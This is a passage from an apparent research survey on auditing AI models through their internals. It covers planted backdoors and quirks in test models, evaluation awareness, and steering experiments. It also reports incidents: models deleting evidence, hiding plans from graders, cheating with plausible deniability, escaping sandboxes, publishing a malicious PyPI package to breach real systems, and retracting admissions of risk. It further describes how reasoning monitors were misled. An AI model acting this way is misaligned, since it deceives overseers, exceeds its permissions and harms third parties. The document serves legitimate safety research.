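The two studies also used different tools. The earlier one relied on token readouts and steering, while the later one tested mixing mainly with activation oracles. Where the later study's logit lens scores were above the noise level, they tended to show lower readability with mixed data, as in the table for the submarine quirk. So their results conflict less than their summaries suggest.

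Adding clean data can strengthen a trait that depends on a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The added lists apparently taught the model that the name distinguished the original 5,000. Adding only unrelated instruction data did not have this effect. The experiment measured behaviour rather than readability, but it is a good reason not to assume that a trait fades as its share of the data shrinks.

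### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a trait can also damage the model in ways that have nothing to do with the trait. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues propose checking each model organism against the original model on three points:

1. It shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
2. It keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
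3. Its written reasoning and its activations carry no obvious marks of the training. To check the reasoning, a language model tries to tell the organism's solutions to school mathematics problems from the original's. To check the activations, another counts how many tokens decoded from the difference between the two models relate to the trait.

The researchers first applied these checks to 80 of the small models from Pando that had learned to answer yes or no without explanation. These models achieved 86% of the original Gemma's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural reasoning. One wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision. The researchers then used DPO to instill the same rules, which restored most of what the models had lost.

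The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Some of the tools' poor performance in Pando may therefore come from damage to the models. But the recovery accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, so it is unlikely to overturn Pando's overall result.

Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those that kept more of their general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens (rank correlation 0.76). So while narrow training can leave marks that make a trait too easy to find, it can also damage a model enough to make the trait harder to find.

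The researchers then planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, each affecting how it answers medical exam questions. One set of models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favoured low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models. All three white-box tools improved on questioning alone for the race bias, but honesty steering made the results worse for the age bias.

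The link between damage and readability also changed direction between biases. The race bias was more readable in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, while the gender bias was less readable in models that had kept more of their chat quality. Checking for damage is still sensible, but nobody can yet use the amount of damage to correct an audit score.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for building test models. They prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning, because it preserved more medical accuracy for all three biases. They also recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones:

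W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

The value q sets how much of the fine-tuning the model keeps, from none at 0, which gives the original model, to all of it at 1. In one model with the age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while a q of 0.6 or less weakened it too much. As q fell, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to as much as 97% of the original model's.

Their third recommendation is not to mix in general chat data without a specific need, which conflicts with the 33-model study's advice to add as much unrelated data as possible. In all six comparisons, mixing made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the original's. One chat dataset was full of formatted text, and models trained with it wrote 11.1% of their reasoning as bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original Llama. The activations of the unmixed medical models already had almost no readable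 trace, so there was little for mixing to remove. A reasonable compromise is to look for a trace first and add unrelated data only if there is one.

All these checks treat closeness to the original model as a sign of realism. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's style and abilities, so a test model that stays very close to its original can be unrealistic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could satisfy the measures without making their test models more realistic.

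### Leaked training data

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, reports similar damage in several public sets of model organisms, including AuditBench. The team tested knowledge, instruction-following, unnecessary refusals, prediction of web text and the consistency of the models' preferences. Most organisms did well on general knowledge, but none came close to matching its original model on every test. Almost all of them had less consistent preferences than their original models.

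The most serious finding for auditing is that AuditBench's document-trained models can bring up PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in their training documents, and their own hidden quirks in response to unrelated prompts. The team tested the versions built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without instructing them to play PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden quirk as an established fact. Given only the words "Imagine a world", one model continued with a passage about the opaque answers of systems like PRISM-4.

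This is further evidence that text completion worked on AuditBench by drawing out training documents. In a comment on the note, independent researchers describe a tool that exploits this leak. It generates many completions and ranks them by how much more likely they are under the audited model than under a reference model. They report that an auditor with this tool found the behaviour in 73% of cases on AuditBench, and in nearly all the document-trained models. Since the tool depends on leaked documents, its success is weak evidence that auditors could find a trait that arose in ordinary training.

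The evidence of general damage is weaker. One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had trained the Qwen models without written reasoning, which probably explains why one of them often failed to use its reasoning section properly. The creator added that the benchmark's main results come from Llama models. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to speak in poems will naturally follow precise instructions less well. These objections don't apply to the leaked documents, although the 15.2% figure covers only the Qwen versions.

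Arcadia Alignment recommends planting traits with training that resembles what developers do, and trying to change a model's motivations instead of forcing the behaviour directly. The team distinguishes realistic test models from severe ones, which show a trait strongly to stress-test a safety method. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* similarly says that worst-case models need not be realistic, because they are meant to set an upper limit on how hard a problem could be. A narrowly trained model with an easily readable trait serves neither purpose, because it is unrealistic and too easy a test.

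### Judging a reported success

A tool's success at finding a planted trait depends heavily on how the researchers planted it. Success on models trained on invented documents may not extend to models trained on conversations, as AuditBench showed, and is even less likely to extend to models with a quirk blended into preference training. A good test includes at least one model whose quirk was blended in this way or distilled from a teacher model. Distilling from a DPO-trained teacher produces a hard case without repeating a whole stage of post-training.

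The report should also give the QER on prompts with and without the trigger. If a trait shows up in most ordinary answers, reading them may be enough to find it, and the tool's result means little without a black-box comparison. If one model shows its trait in 70% of relevant answers and another in 10%, that difference alone may explain a difference in the tool's scores. AuditBench did not match its models on how often they show their traits, which could explain some of the gap between its document-trained and transcript-trained models.

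A score obtained with a reference model applies only to auditors who have a comparable one. Developers can usually use an earlier version of their own model, but outside auditors often can't. Tests also often use the exact model that the researchers fine-tuned as the reference. Using a version from before general preference training makes the test harder and more realistic.

Testing a tool on many models may not show that it works broadly. Ten quirks planted by one recipe in one base model may all carry the same artefact of that recipe, so a tool that detects the artefact would succeed on all ten. *The Model Organism Lottery* therefore recommends testing each tool on several recipes, data sources and base models, and not drawing conclusions from any single one. The successes on the model that pleases reward models are encouraging but narrow by this standard, because they involve one goal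 that researchers planted largely through invented documents.

Failures on deliberately trained models may not carry over to ordinary ones either. The students and integrated models on which most tools failed had only about a billion parameters, and some showed their quirk in about a tenth of relevant answers. A stronger trait in a larger model might be easier to detect. But the researchers altered only one stage of post-training, and they expect traits that arise earlier to be harder to detect.

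## Audits developers have run before and after release

Some developers now examine the internals of their ordinary models, which have no planted trait to score the audit against. As far as Anthropic knows, it was the first to do this for a leading commercial model before release. It reports the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the document that describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it.

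### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored so well

Sonnet 4.5 looked much safer than its predecessors when judged by behaviour alone. Anthropic tests its models on invented scenarios in which, for example, a model could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown. Earlier Claude models consistently crossed ethical lines in these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice over about 52,000 prompts.

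But Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely to write that it might be in a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Models rarely behave harmfully in runs where they mention a test, so a good score might only show how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Discarding the runs that mention a test would solve the problem only if the model always mentioned its suspicions.

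To look for suspicion the model did not express in writing, the researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from partway through post-training and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same text and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. On the test scenarios, the top ten included features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two of the four sets of scenarios.

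The same lists also contained features for programming syntax and word fragments, so the researchers had to use judgement to pick out the interesting ones. Two controls make their choice more convincing. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining text, and most of the changes on general chat questions concerned the format of the conversation. For one set of scenarios, the researchers also measured features only on the prompts, so those features can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

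The model appears to have acquired some of its evaluation awareness during post-training. The researchers suspect that it could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more prominent. Training may have encouraged this directly, because one set of scenarios, the synthetic honeypots, closely resembles scenarios Anthropic used in training.

Some features had become less active, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. The researchers took this as a sign of genuine improvement. They found no features for deception or secrecy among the notable changes, but they acknowledged that this doesn't rule out deception.

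They also compared the models' outputs with a method called logit diff amplification, which exaggerates whatever training changed. For each possible next token, it combines the scores from the final model and an earlier one:

amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

If a word that begins a remark about testing has a score of 3 in the final model and 1 in the earlier one, its amplified score with α = 1 is 5. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and sooner than the final model. In one scenario, it described the situation as designed to pressure it, while the final model treated the situation as real. The tendency to mention tests was therefore present in the final model's token probabilities even when its answer didn't show it.

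### Suppressing the suspicion

These comparisons don't show whether unwritten suspicion affected the model's behaviour. To test this, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had grown. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

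| Test scenarios | Responses that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and steering against some of them led to misaligned actions. In one scenario, company emails revealed that a compliance scan could soon expose the model's misconduct. The unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction that represents being tested, the model deleted the files.

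As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misaligned actions. This control is weaker for the four directions made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale them to that strength. The researchers also chose strengths by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. In the file-deletion case, the model unusually did not reason about the deletion, and the researchers suggest that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

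The researchers got similar results when an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model. When they suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model trained a content filter on user data marked as off limits, while stating that this violated the policy. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own goals. Recognising a test may therefore just remind the model of its principles, without the model intending to fool the testers.

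The researchers also looked for the same link without steering. They took 1,000 responses from the early snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of the four features predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Unwritten suspicion of being tested, as measured by these features, therefore explains a small part of why the model behaves well in some runs and badly in others.

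An auditor looking only at behavioural scores would have attributed all of the improvement over earlier models to better values. The steering results suggest that part of it, though probably not most, came from recognising tests. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on fewer honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering (about 11%). The gap was much wider on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time. This is one of the clearest cases in which examining a model's internals added something to an audit, and Samuel Marks expects interpretability to be most useful in cases of this kind.

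### Suspicions the model does not mention

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects a test without mentioning it, which the steering experiments do not show. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one scenario, in which the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons without mentioning a test, but the NLA explanations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model.

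In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA explanations indicated more than 5% of the time that the model suspected a test. In most of the 16, the model almost never wrote that it suspected one. A developer who discarded only the runs where the model wrote this would therefore have kept many in which it may have recognised the test.

Auditors can't directly verify what Opus 4.6 suspected, so they check the verbaliser's explanations for consistency. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if the explanations mention it at many positions. That check fails if the verbaliser tends to mention tests whenever a scenario is dramatic.

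Comparing evaluations with real conversations is more informative. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely separate evaluations from real use. That difference could come from the prompts' subject and style, as it could in the sandbagging games. Sonnet 5 mentions tests considerably more often than earlier models did, but Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

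OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied the same question in 2025 by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added them. This finding agrees with the Sonnet 4.5 results. Editing the reasoning doesn't depend on interpreting a feature correctly, but it can only change suspicions that the model has written down.

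### Watching Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic also used internal features to search Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability* describes an automated system that flagged transcripts in which a feature of interest was in the top 1% of its activity. Some of the flagged transcripts showed manipulation or bypassing security. In one, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

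A top-1% threshold flags some transcripts even if the model behaves perfectly, so the number of flags doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is. The system is useful for choosing which of an enormous number of transcripts to read. A person reading a flagged transcript can see whether the model broke a rule, whatever the guilt feature represents.

Some findings do depend on the readings themselves. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same unofficial summary, an NLA verbaliser describes the model as planning to cheat "while maintaining plausible deniability". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader without writing any of this down. A monitor that reads only written reasoning would have missed the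 plan, but it is hard to prove that a model had a plan it never wrote down.

Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In its risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but said the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles.

Models continue to recognise tests, which complicates the results. Anthropic's latest releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

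In the same round of testing, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running a model safely) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. As with Sonnet 4.5, some of this large improvement could come from the models recognising the test.

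Anthropic still rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based partly on interpretability research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi tentatively agrees, but notes that the model is better at acting covertly, which weakens some of the arguments for that rating.

### Attacks on real systems

In 2026 Anthropic also had to explain why four of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

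In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, to reach its target. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

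The new diagnosis is that the model reasoned in a biased way about whether the environment was real and pursued the task recklessly. The best evidence for the bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the history of the exercise. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

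The researchers also restarted the exercise from chosen points with edited evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, they made its surroundings look more real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, much as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

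Another test suggests that the model's own preceding actions made it more likely to continue. It stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to stay within the task came last in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

### What the internals added

Anthropic used NLAs and a second tool, the template lens (T-lens), to look for differences between the models' stated beliefs and their internal states. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. It can't confabulate a story, but it gives only a score for each word. Anthropic treated a concept as meaningfully supported when both tools indicated it, a stricter test than repetition within NLA explanations.

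For Mythos 5, the readings weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. For an unreleased research model that had also broken into outside systems, they weakly suggested that it had rationalised the evidence in order to continue. Neither result would have been enough to overturn the July diagnosis. The main grounds for overturning it came from the experiments with isolated and edited evidence, which need no access to the model's internals.

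Anthropic places the most trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But written reasoning had led to the withdrawn diagnosis, and the follow-up answers had problems too. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of answers when it was told that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite the risk it had just admitted, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated.

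The models also failed in different ways. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged being in a real environment 89% of the time, but asserted 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. A probe for whether a model thinks its environment is real would not have caught the mistake about permission. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and got the answer wrong. It stopped only when it later came across a real company's name and realised its mistake.

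Anthropic could not trace the bias to a single cause in training. The researchers found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, so they doubt the training environments directly reward it. Adding more alignment training reduced it. Biased reasoning has no obvious signature to search for, whereas in the case of Claude's replies in Russian, researchers had used an NLA to find a recognisable kind of faulty data.

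Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 had not revealed misalignment this severe, and no earlier test had combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When the researchers recreated the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the test can't show whether they would have avoided them on the real internet.

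Monitoring the written reasoning had a related weakness. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that nothing was real also misled the monitor. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead, but if its evidence were as weak as the NLA and T-lens readings here, it could also raise many false alarms.

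### Two teams change direction

Cases like these have changed what interpretability researchers work on. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now picks safety problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and measures progress by experiment. Nanda opens his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an influential example.

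The audit suits his argument because it produced a useful result without a full explanation. Anthropic's researchers did not know how evaluation awareness affected the model's choices. They needed only directions that plausibly represented evaluation awareness, a way to suppress those directions, and controls.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had moved away from its long-term attempt to break models into understandable components and describe how they interact, which has proved difficult to do completely. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It continues basic research on how models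 think and generalise.

One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents. Besides the four break-ins, the team has worked on a case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain that case.

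Lindsey reports that tools that translate activations into text are proving more tractable than complete explanations, and that Anthropic already bases some production monitors on them. The team does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary defence. That fits the incident assessment, where the same kind of tool gave only weak evidence even though researchers had weeks to study the transcripts.

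Some researchers still pursue fuller explanations. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could now understand most neurons even in very large models. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his preliminary estimate that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Some OpenAI staff called it a historic result, while several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. Even if the estimate is right, knowing each neuron's function does not explain how billions of connections combine to produce a decision. But it could help auditors interpret a model's activity without training an SAE for every model.

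### Who checks the auditors

Most of the evidence on released models comes from their developers, and the most detailed white-box audits come from one company, Anthropic. The developer chooses the tests, the features to investigate and the results to publish, and it benefits commercially if the model looks safe. Anthropic has published findings that reflect badly on its models, including the withdrawn diagnosis, but outsiders can't repeat its experiments without the model's weights.

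Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the four break-ins independently for at least eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check how Anthropic interpreted the model's written reasoning, but not how it interpreted the activations.

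OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will analyse model internals, with a focus on monitoring and debugging training runs. Apollo Research will investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. The assessors can get access to training data and checkpoints, which would let them compare a model with its earlier versions.

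Their independence has limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The newsletter argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.
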